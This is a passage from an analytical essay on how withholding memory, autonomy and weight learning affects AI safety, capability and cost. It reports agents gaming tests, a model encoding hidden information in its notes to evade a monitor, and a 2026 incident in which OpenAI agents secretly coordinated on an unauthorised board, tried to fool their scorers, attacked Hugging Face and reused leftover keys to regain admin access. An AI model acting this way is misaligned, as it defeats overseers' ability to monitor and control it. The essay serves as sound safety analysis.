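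In a study by Bensal and colleagues, most of the sycophancy came from the memory systems, and much of that came from their design. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer in 1.0% of cases with no background, 5.7% with the full conversation and 41.2% with the memory system Mem0. The conversation accounts for roughly 4.7 percentage points of the 40.2-point increase, and the memory system for the other 35.5. With Zep, the best of the three memory systems on these questions, the memory system accounts for only 12.4 points. On science questions, neither the conversation nor the memory system adds more than about three points.

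In the password experiment, the dangerous note came from an earlier session, so an agent without stored memory would not have had it. But the increase in violations came from the unrelated text around the note, and a long enough session could probably produce a similar increase.

Researchers have measured the least harm from weight learning, mainly because they have tested it least. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, and extra safety training recovered only 3.25 percentage points in the one case for which they give a figure. The coding agent with stored strategies lost far more of its refusals, but deleting the strategies would restore all those refusals. The experiments therefore give developers good reason to limit what an assistant stores and how widely it searches its records, but a weaker reason to remove memory altogether. They provide no evidence that a model's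 safeguards would survive continued weight learning from its users.

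## Whether systems without memory or learning stay within bounds

An AI system that forgets each session and whose weights never change may still carry false records or bad lessons into later sessions, or prepare for those sessions. Supporters of withholding hope these limits will prevent both. But training can favour behaviour that brings benefits after the session, even when developers meant to reward only what happens during it. And a system that keeps no records can still leave information in a file, on a web page or with a person, and receive it again later.

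### How selection can favour planning ahead

Training rewards a myopic learner only for the immediate result of each action. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such learners ignore the future.

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news service that scores its recommendation system on how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing the users, such as by driving away people whose tastes are hard to predict. A myopic system would normally not learn the second method because the benefit comes later. They wanted to know what would reveal this hidden incentive to the system.

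They used a simple game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move:

| | Reward if it defects now | Reward if it cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A truly myopic learner should defect every time. The researchers wanted defection in this game, because cooperation means the learner is giving up immediate reward to get more later.

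With ordinary training, the myopic learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, the software replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. Each learner still trained only on its current reward. But a learner that happened to cooperate earned 0 while habitual defectors earned −0.5, so the software kept and copied it. Large populations often ended up cooperating because selection favored the longer-term benefits of cooperation, which the training rule ignored.

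Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed even without selection. The researchers set it to ignore all future rewards, but in three of five runs it still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. A learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates therefore credited the current move with the effect of the previous one. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero is not enough to make a learner myopic.

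In a simulated news service, selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it can't be used to estimate how much real services do this.

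Companies often choose between versions of a product. Suppose a firm tries two frozen, memoryless language tutors and keeps the one whose students return most often over the next month. Neither tutor remembers anyone, and training never rewarded either for return visits. But if one tends to stop in the middle of an interesting exercise, and this brings students back, the firm will keep that one. After many releases, the firm could have a tutor that is very good at bringing students back, though nobody asked for this and no single session rewards it. In their safety case, Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between saved versions by their results after release, and these experiments support that rule. However, the experiments are small, and the learner in the game had only one adjustable number, while a language model has billions.

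Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any investment. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the game, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

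### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

A learner that really is myopic has a different problem. Like the overnight coding agent that would skip its documentation, it won't do useful preparation unless someone rewards the preparation itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method comes from Google DeepMind. For each action, training maximises only

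*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, which can be a person or another model, has to judge the action without seeing what it led to.

An overseer who understands why documentation helps could give the overnight agent five points for writing it and none for creating an extra account with wide permissions. Under an ordinary episodic objective, the agent would still have a reason to create the account if it led to more reward later that night. Under MONA, an action gets no credit for rewards at later steps, even within the same night.

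The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of actions that its designer would not want, and at least two of the actions are needed for it to work. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so trivial code would pass.
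- A language model assessed loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in its notes in code and use it in the decision.
- In a simple grid world, an agent moved blocks while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and score twice when it should have scored once.

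MONA prevented the hack in all three tasks. In the programming task, the MONA agent earned less training reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so the evidence about longer plans comes from the grid world.

The overseer's foresight could work well even when its estimates were noisy. It was more important that the overseer did not know the results. When approval depended on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return even though the training was still myopic. Something similar happened in the game when selection depended on later scores.

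MONA leaves other problems unsolved. It doesn't stop an agent from flattering its user, because flattery can earn a reward in one step. The agent also has an incentive to convince the overseer that a bad action is good. Although MONA removes the reward for long-range scheming, the model could keep a tendency to scheme this way that it picked up elsewhere in training.

The method may also reduce performance, because an agent trained this way learns only plans that its overseer can recognise as good. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. No human overseer could have predicted how good it was. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought the dangers from those systems were too limited to justify giving up such discoveries. A year and a half later, agents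 at OpenAI attacked another company.

### When files and people do the remembering

Even a perfectly myopic system can be affected by its own past. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, resetting the internal state *z* after every session does not prevent the input *x* from containing something an earlier session produced. The simplest example is the files that an overnight coding agent leaves behind.

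People can carry information between sessions too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, in which Adele Lopez describes "spiral personas", characters that chatbots take on in some conversations. The personas tend to persuade users to bring them back in many other chats, post descriptions of them online, and share "seed prompts", text that helps other people call up the same character. This works even if the model has no memory, because a user can paste the seed prompt into a new session and put the character back in the context window.

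Lopez's account is good evidence that people can act as a chatbot's memory, since one user with a saved prompt is enough to do it. It is weak evidence about how often this happens or how much the chatbot's persuasion contributes, because Lopez describes cases rather than an experiment, and people also share invented characters for fun without encouragement. Some of the chatbots may also have had stored memory switched on, in which case the users were not their only memory. A better test would give people a memoryless chatbot, have it ask only half of them to bring a character back, and count how many in each half did so.

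### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In a much better documented case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments in July 2026 to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. But these agents all installed software from the same internal server, and some found a way to leave messages for one another on it.

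The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to fool the software that would score them. METR thinks the main purpose of the attack was to find out how that software worked.

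Information on the board outlasted the session that produced it. The testing system sometimes reset an agent's working environment, and METR notes that a reset would return the agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its messages on the board. Some agents seem to have saved notes there for this reason. The agent that started the main board also passed its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and more computation left. The newer agent later coordinated hundreds of others.

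METR doesn't attribute the attack to any change in the models' weights during it, and did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's technical report covers some of that history. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later identified cases in which agents first left notes "as a form of external memory" or to test a system, and others then inferred that they were not alone. Training rewarded some of this behaviour.

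On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the old messages. By 8 July there was a new board, on which agents wrote messages as folder names. The new board belonged to new test runs, which could not read the old messages, although Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) presents it as persistence by the agents. OpenAI says that the agents behind it came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed, and that this training probably made the idea more obvious. If so, the habit was in the model's weights, so it survived the erasure of the server and would also have survived freezing the model.

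Many sessions also lasted several days, and their transcripts often reached many millions of tokens. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more computation for reasoning. Agents also used the board mostly for hard tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 22% in the test that no model had ever solved.

Some agents ran risky experiments that might ruin their own chances, or arranged for information to reach the board after their own run had ended. These actions could help only other sessions, so an agent pursuing only its own score had no reason to take them. They are a reason not to assume that an agent's behaviour will stop at the end of its episode because its task does. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which some agents had an official tool for working together.

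On 19 July, after most of these agents had stopped, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server. The later agents used these to regain administrator access without needing any memory of the earlier activity.

The incident is not a fair test of withholding because these agents worked for days without supervision, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. That 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would do so. METR's count of messages is fairly solid because it comes from the server's records. Its account of the agents' motives is less certain because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts,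 and those agents made mistakes.

### What it takes for a stateless system to be bounded

The limits of a session hold only if nothing one session produces can affect what another receives. A developer can get close to this by giving each session its own environment and destroying it afterwards. Sessions should have read-only access to any service they share. People can keep full logs, as long as later sessions can't open them.

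These rules have to apply to sessions that run at the same time as well as to those that follow one another, because forgetting at the end of a session doesn't separate two sessions that are still running. Drexler's plan to have systems that forget after each session criticise one another's work depends on keeping simultaneous sessions separate, since critics that share a writable folder could coordinate without remembering anything.

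A developer can test for leaks between sessions by running two different first sessions, following each with an identical second session, and checking whether the second sessions behave differently. The test has to be repeated many times because the outputs vary by chance. It will also miss any route that the agents don't use while the developer is watching, and some routes are not obvious places to look, such as a server for installing software that agents use to leave messages.

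A translation service can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a coding agent can't, because its job is to change files that the next session will read. Its developer could have a person check the changes before the next session starts. This check would limit the agent's autonomy, and it would provide the protection that people expected from the lack of memory.

A developer cannot reset the users but can restrict what the system tells them. A predictor that answers only in whole percentages, as Bengio's Scientist AI might, has 101 possible answers, so each one carries less than seven bits (2⁷ = 128). A 100-word seed prompt has about 500 letters, or about 500 bits at the common estimate of one bit per letter of English, so the predictor would need more than 70 answers to pass it on. But even a short answer can change the events that the predictor is later asked about. If it predicts a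 60% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely.

Long sessions weaken all these protections, because a reset can't prevent or undo anything that happens before it. An agent that runs for a week has that long to build on its own work, find other agents or do damage.

The same limits have to apply to training, so a developer would also need something like Bengio and colleagues' ban on learning from consequences. Companies may find it hardest to stop choosing between model versions based on their results with users, because firms such as Cursor use those results to find out whether a new model is better.

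## What withholding costs in capability, money and market position

A company currently gives up little by withholding learning through weight updates, because the available methods work unevenly and notes can partly replace it. It gives up more by withholding stored memory or autonomy, since customers already rely on both for work that lasts longer than one session.

### What weight learning adds now

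*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of improving a model after its original training. In three of its four tests, the researchers applied all eight in stages, starting from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. After each stage, they tested the model on the material from every stage to see what it had learned and forgotten.

| Approach | Methods | What changes |
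|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA, ACE | Written instructions or advice in the context window |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | SFT | All the weights, using correct answers |
| Self-distillation | SDFT, SDPO | All the weights, using the model's own earlier version as a guide |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | All the weights, using rewards for correct answers |
| Compressed context | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained attachment, or temporary changes to a few layers |

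In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared while the model was learning biology. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above those of the untrained model. The compressed-context methods barely improved the model's performance on any of the tasks.

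Another test used copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the model studied 500 facts that had changed, and the researchers also tested it on 50 that had not. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 1.6 points out of 100 on average without a similar drop.

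The test itself may have caused some of the damage. Many Wikipedia edits alter only the formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with edits that reflected real changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then kept the unchanged facts but learned none of the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO finished at about 0.22 on changed facts, versus 0.17 for the untrained model.

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62% and Cartridges' stayed between 55% and 58%, while GRPO and both prompt methods became less accurate. But each year had only 50 test reports, so the standard error for one year is about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50)). The 62% comes from near the end of the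 sequence, when few later years were left to test, and could be partly luck.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most settings and that a model sometimes has to learn by updating its weights. But no method was best in every setting, and the best gains were often a few points. They warn that results might differ for larger models or models that reason before answering.

If a developer trains in-house and releases frozen snapshots, customers have to wait for each version and get no training on their own data. Training a separate copy for each customer would be expensive anyway. Each stage of the experiment took up to an hour on eight H100 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, one update costs up to $24, which is trivial for a shared model, but updating a million separately trained copies would cost up to $24 million.

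### Notes as a substitute for changing the weights

According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, notes can do most of what people want from updating a model's weights. After each task, the model would write short memories that stay in its context window and longer documentation in files it can search.

The essay illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A model has a context window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each. The other half of the window then lasts:

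500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If the model saved only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. Before then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. Under this scheme, the notes hold information about a particular job, and general ability improves only with new models.

Notes also have practical advantages over weights trained for each customer. A customer that switches to a new model can keep its notes but would have to repeat any custom training. A company that won't let a developer train on its confidential documents can still let an assistant keep notes on them.

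The July comparison partly supports the essay. Prompt methods made the largest gains on changed facts in the original Wikipedia test. In the fourth test, agents carried out linked steps in a working copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook of written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training a smaller model's weights raised its rate on the same chains from zero to 40.0%. But the training examples came from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so a developer could have done this training before release.

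The forgetting in the first test is weaker evidence against notes than it looks, because GEPA and ACE kept revising one set of instructions as the subject changed. An assistant with a separate file for each subject would have less reason to overwrite anything. The failure on annual reports is a bigger problem for notes, because the pattern shows up only faintly across hundreds of reports and no single one contains a clear lesson for a model to write down.

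One commenter on the essay made a similar objection using chess, arguing that a model can learn the rules from its context and play a game, but can't become as good as the best human players by reading roughly as many games as they have studied. The author replied that the model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and so play better each time. Neither had tested this, and the essay describes its training method as an untested sketch. Another commenter likened a model's notes to a beginner's crib sheet, which takes up attention that an expert, who already knows the subject, can spend on the problem.

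Stored notes seem to be a good substitute for weight learning when the assistant needs facts, preferences and procedures, but a doubtful one for skills that people acquire through practice. The extreme case is inventing new fields, where Byrnes doubts that notes would be enough. A company that withholds weight learning gives up fairly little if it allows notes, but if it withholds both, its customers have to re-enter everything themselves.

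### The same agent with and without memory

Memory helps most after a session has ended. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of agents for operating spacecraft, used the same 2,240 cases to compare a baseline agent with versions that had either Mem0 or a system that searches past records. Mem0 is the memory system that made models more sycophantic in Bensal and colleagues' study.

| | Gain in the same session | Gain after a restart |
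|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 4.43 points | 54.61 points |
| Search of past records | 5.50 points | 38.33 points |

Within a session, a separate memory added little because the agent could still see the whole history. The two memory systems scored about the same until a restart cut off that history, and then they differed by 16 points. A company that tests memory only within a session could therefore choose the wrong system. The gains are so large partly because many of the questions depend on earlier interactions, and an agent that answers unrelated questions would gain far less.

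*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows how much the effect of removing memory depends on the task. The researchers removed one kind of record at a time from a robot's control system and repeated the same 800 episodes. Without its record of a route, the robot scored 90 points lower on one task that needed the route and 46 points lower on another. Without a count of flashes, it scored 62 points lower on a task that required counting. Scores changed much less on tasks that didn't need the missing record.

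Records like these seem to matter mostly within a task, and most proposals for withholding memory would still allow them. The same applies to short-term memory in *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), where phone-operating agents retained no information once the researchers removed it. Banning working records as well as lasting ones would therefore reduce capability much more.

Agents on long tasks also need the right kind of record. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 36 tasks that each required a set number of verified results. The agent succeeded on 44.4% of the tasks when it remembered which search pages it had already seen, and on 72.2% when it also kept a running record of candidates that it could check and submit. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), memory generally improved the average score of an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model, though the gain varied by field. Showing the agent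 its entire memory at every step scored 2.8 points lower than showing it only what was relevant.

Sometimes an agent does better without a memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) tested learning agents in mazes. On a single map, one design that carried a summary forward got steadily worse until it did worse than a version with no memory. When the maze changed every 1,000 steps, it reached a few goals on the second map and almost none afterwards, while the version without memory kept up a steady rate. The paper's main memory design did not have this problem.

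Most of these papers propose a memory system, so their authors had reason to choose tasks where memory matters. The results are good evidence that withholding memory can ruin an agent's performance on such tasks, but weak evidence of how common those tasks are in ordinary office work.

### The price of rereading

Some of what memory provides is available without it, because a user can give the system the same documents every time. Suppose a project has 200,000 tokens of documents and the model's provider charges $4 per million tokens of input. Reading them costs:

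200,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.80 per session, or $40 for 50 sessions

A 2,000-token memory note costs $0.008 per session, or $0.40 for the same 50 sessions. Reading the documents once to write the note adds $0.80. The note is a hundredth as long as the documents, so it leaves out nearly everything in them. If the model has to reread the originals in one session in ten, those five readings add $4.00 and bring the total to $5.20, plus a small charge for writing the note.

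Caching narrows the gap. Before a model writes an answer it has to process its input, and a provider can save the results of this processing. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses them and charges less. With an assumed discount of 90%, the first reading costs $0.80 and the other 49 cost $0.08 each:

$0.80 + 49 × $0.08 = $4.72

With caching, the cost is close to that of a note with occasional rereading. But providers usually keep a cache for only minutes or hours, and a change near the beginning of the text invalidates everything cached after it. A coding agent that starts 50 sessions in one afternoon would get most of the discount, while a lawyer who opens the file once a day might get none. Caching also requires the provider to keep a processed copy of the customer's text between sessions, which is part of what withholding memory is meant to prevent.

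Prices keep falling too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A cut of that size would reduce the $40 in the example to $32.

Rereading can also make an agent less accurate. *Remember When It Matters* found a small loss from showing an agent too much, and *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) found a larger one. When the agent in the second paper kept a full history of its actions instead of a compressed one, its success rate fell by 7.3 percentage points on web shopping tasks and 6.7 points on travel planning. It also used 2.4 times as many tokens on the shopping tasks and 1.8 times as many on travel planning.

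Staff time may cost more than computing. If an employee spends three minutes at the start of each session finding the right files and explaining what happened last time, that adds up to two and a half hours over 50 sessions. At $40 an hour, this costs $100, more than twice the full price of rereading the documents.

### What a limit on unattended work would exclude

METR's time horizons give a rough way to estimate the capability lost by limiting a model's autonomy. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives an agent many tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%.

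Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. With a curve of the type METR uses, its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

*P* = 16 ÷ (16 + *t*)

A rule that no agent may take on more than four hours of human work without a check would exclude eight-hour tasks, which this model completes 67% of the time, and 32-hour tasks, which it completes 33% of the time.

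Under the rule, a person could still assign the eight-hour task in two halves and check the work in between. If each half is as hard as a typical four-hour task, the model completes both 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even if the check doesn't help. If the person catches every failure and the model gets one more try at each failed half with the same chance of success, each half succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 92%. The limit might improve results on work that divides cleanly, though Ngo doubts that much complex work does.

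These checks would take a lot of human attention. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's own figures, says that the company's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, or about 46 hours of running time. If the agents were checked after every hour of running time, each researcher would have to review something every ten and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Checking every four hours would still mean about 11 reviews a day.

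A limit on running time is also different from a limit on task length. An agent might finish in one hour what takes a person a day, so a two-hour limit could still allow very long tasks.

The horizons are uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind that chart. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction to the modelling, which METR (2026) explained in March, lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of growth barely changed under different assumptions, but that an error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

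Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A three-minute limit would therefore exclude many tasks that agents do nearly as well as the ones it allows.

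Agents do worse on real work than METR's time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Naam uses company data like this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

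A four-hour limit at OpenAI would therefore have excluded few successes in March and many more by the autumn. Success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A company could let agents run longer when monitoring training runs and lose much less than it would by setting the same limit for all work.

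For work that depends on judgement, people have to check the results anyway. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

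AI developers may have the most to lose from a limit. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. But researchers were still in control and mostly used the models as assistants, so a rule that kept people in charge of each project might preserve most of the gain. METR expects fully autonomous work to matter more soon. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

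### What customers pay for

OpenAI has expanded ChatGPT's memory every year since 2024, and it offered the June 2026 version to paying subscribers first, which suggests it thinks they value memory. The company also designed GPT-6.2 Astra for longer projects, such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, and at launch it promoted the model's score on a test of multi-step work. Requiring a person to approve each step would remove much of what that product offers.

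Agent use among OpenAI's researchers suggests how much heavy users might pay for agents. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used around $23,000. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, iXBT reports. But these staff work for the company that makes the agents, and they were not spending their own money. The survey also asked about agents as a whole, and staff might value an agent that asks for approval almost as much as a more autonomous one.

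Companies have two commercial reasons to personalise an assistant. Personalisation improves its answers, at least on tasks that depend on the past, and makes it harder for customers to switch to a rival. A customer whose assistant has two years of notes on her clients would have to transfer those notes or start again if she switched. A company can gain from this lock-in even when memory does little for accuracy. If customers could export their notes in a standard format, companies would gain less from lock-in, and the commercial case for memory would depend on its usefulness.

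The commercial case for weight learning is narrower than the case for memory. Cursor's live training improved Tab, its autocomplete model, much more than its general agent. Both learn from all users together, so we can't tell from either how much a customer would pay for a model that learns only from her. A company that withheld memory while its rivals sold it would probably lose more customers than one that withheld weight learning, which no rival sells in a general form.

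### What a company saves

Lower costs offset some of the lost revenue. A provider that deletes each session can't leak last year's conversations or show one customer's records to another. It also has fewer old records to search when someone asks it to delete their data. The provider gets these benefits only if it deletes its logs too, and many providers keep logs to investigate abuse or fix faults.

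Stateless systems are also easier to run. Any server can handle any request, because no server holds data the next session needs. If demand doubles, the company adds more identical servers. If one server fails between sessions, another can take over without restoring any data. With stored memory, the company has to back up the records, keep copies in agreement and make sure each session gets the right customer's notes. An agent restored from yesterday's backup might repeat a payment it made this morning.

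Almost all the storage saved comes from withholding weight learning. A 2,000-token note takes up about 8 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a million users would take 8 gigabytes. A copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a separate copy for each of those users would take 16 million gigabytes. Small trainable attachments would need far less storage than full copies, but the company would still have to load the right one for each user.

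A translation service could have these savings and lose almost nothing, because its customers rarely need it to remember earlier text. For a company that sells a coding agent, the savings would have to outweigh the time its customers spend explaining the same project again each day.

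## How easily users and outside software restore what was withheld

When a company withholds memory, autonomy or learning through weight updates from a model, its customers can restore some of these properties by building software around it. Memory requires a database and a program that inserts old notes into the next prompt, and autonomy requires tools, a timer and a loop that keeps calling the model. Learning through weight updates is much harder to restore, because it requires either the weights or a training service that the company chooses to sell.

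### Adding memory from outside

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) gave lasting memory to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without changing either model. GPT-4's context window then held about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 140 short messages. MemGPT treats the window like a computer's small working memory and a database like its disk.

MemGPT divides the model's context window into three parts: fixed instructions that list the memory commands the model can use, a small block of notes with key facts about the user, and recent messages. It also copies every message into a database. To save or look up something, the model writes a command in its output, and MemGPT runs the command and adds the result to the window. When the window is about 70% full, MemGPT inserts a warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, MemGPT replaces perhaps half of the messages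 with a summary. The originals stay in the database, where the model can search for them.

With a program like this, the programmer who wants the day first in her dates doesn't need her assistant's maker to offer memory.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of those conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less, from 38.7% to 66.9%, perhaps because a weaker model uses MemGPT's commands less well. Large gains were likely, since the researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer without the earlier conversations. But the researchers achieved these gains with an outside program, on models they could not alter.

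MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The paper also describes newer systems such as HiAgent, which groups memories by the subgoals of a long task. Developers no longer have to build these systems themselves. RAND lists ready-made memory modules, including Mem0 and Zep, which Bensal and colleagues tested for sycophancy. Choosing what to load is the hard part. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns of "memory blindness", in which the software has stored a fact but the model has no sign that it exists.

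Users who don't want to install anything can keep a text file and paste it in at the start of each session. For people who want memory, then, withholding it is only an inconvenience. Withholding it probably has more effect on the many people who never change a product's defaults.

### A loop, some tools and a timer

A model answers a request once and stops. A program can turn it into an agent by sending it a task and a list of available commands, running the command it writes, adding the result to the context window and calling the model again. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished. MemGPT already worked this way in 2023. The model could add a flag to a command to get another turn immediately, and the software could also run the model on a schedule, without a message from the user.

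The loop is a few lines of ordinary code. The tools determine how much harm a mistake can do, since a loop that can only search a library catalogue is fairly safe even if it runs all night. This outside software also controls whether a person approves each action, so a user can give an agent more autonomy by removing the approval step.

Running a model in a loop doesn't make it more skilled, however. A model that loses track of its task after ten steps will still do so when software calls it a thousand times. Developers have reduced this problem by training models on long tasks. A company that wanted a more durable limit on autonomy could leave out some of that training, but its model would then be worse at supervised work too.

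### What OpenClaw adds to a model

OpenClaw is an open-source program that combines memory and autonomy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), it began as a side project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can call models from rival companies, including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

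OpenClaw's memory consists mostly of text files. *Agents Unleashed* lists the default ones, which include a file about the user, one with rules for the agent's behaviour and one called HEARTBEAT.md, which tells the agent when and how to connect to other applications. *ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the start of each session as:

*C*₀ = *W* ∥ *u*

The software joins the content of the memory files to the user's instruction and gives the model the result as its opening context. Both the user and the agent can change the files, so something the agent read last week can affect how it handles today's instruction, even though the weights stay frozen.

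United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* describes OpenClaw's heartbeat, a background program that checks in at intervals, reads files, sends emails and runs commands while its owner sleeps. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw can also hold risky actions until a person approves them. The owner, rather than the company that trained the model, therefore decides how autonomously the system acts.

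*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) lists two further parts: a gateway that selects which model to call and a public collection of add-on skills. Because the memory stays on the owner's computer, OpenClaw users could switch to another company's model and keep their accumulated notes if one company stopped serving them. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher quoted in IBM's *OpenClaw*, thinks OpenClaw challenges the idea that one provider has to control an agent's model, memory, tools and security.

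### How many people use it, and what has gone wrong

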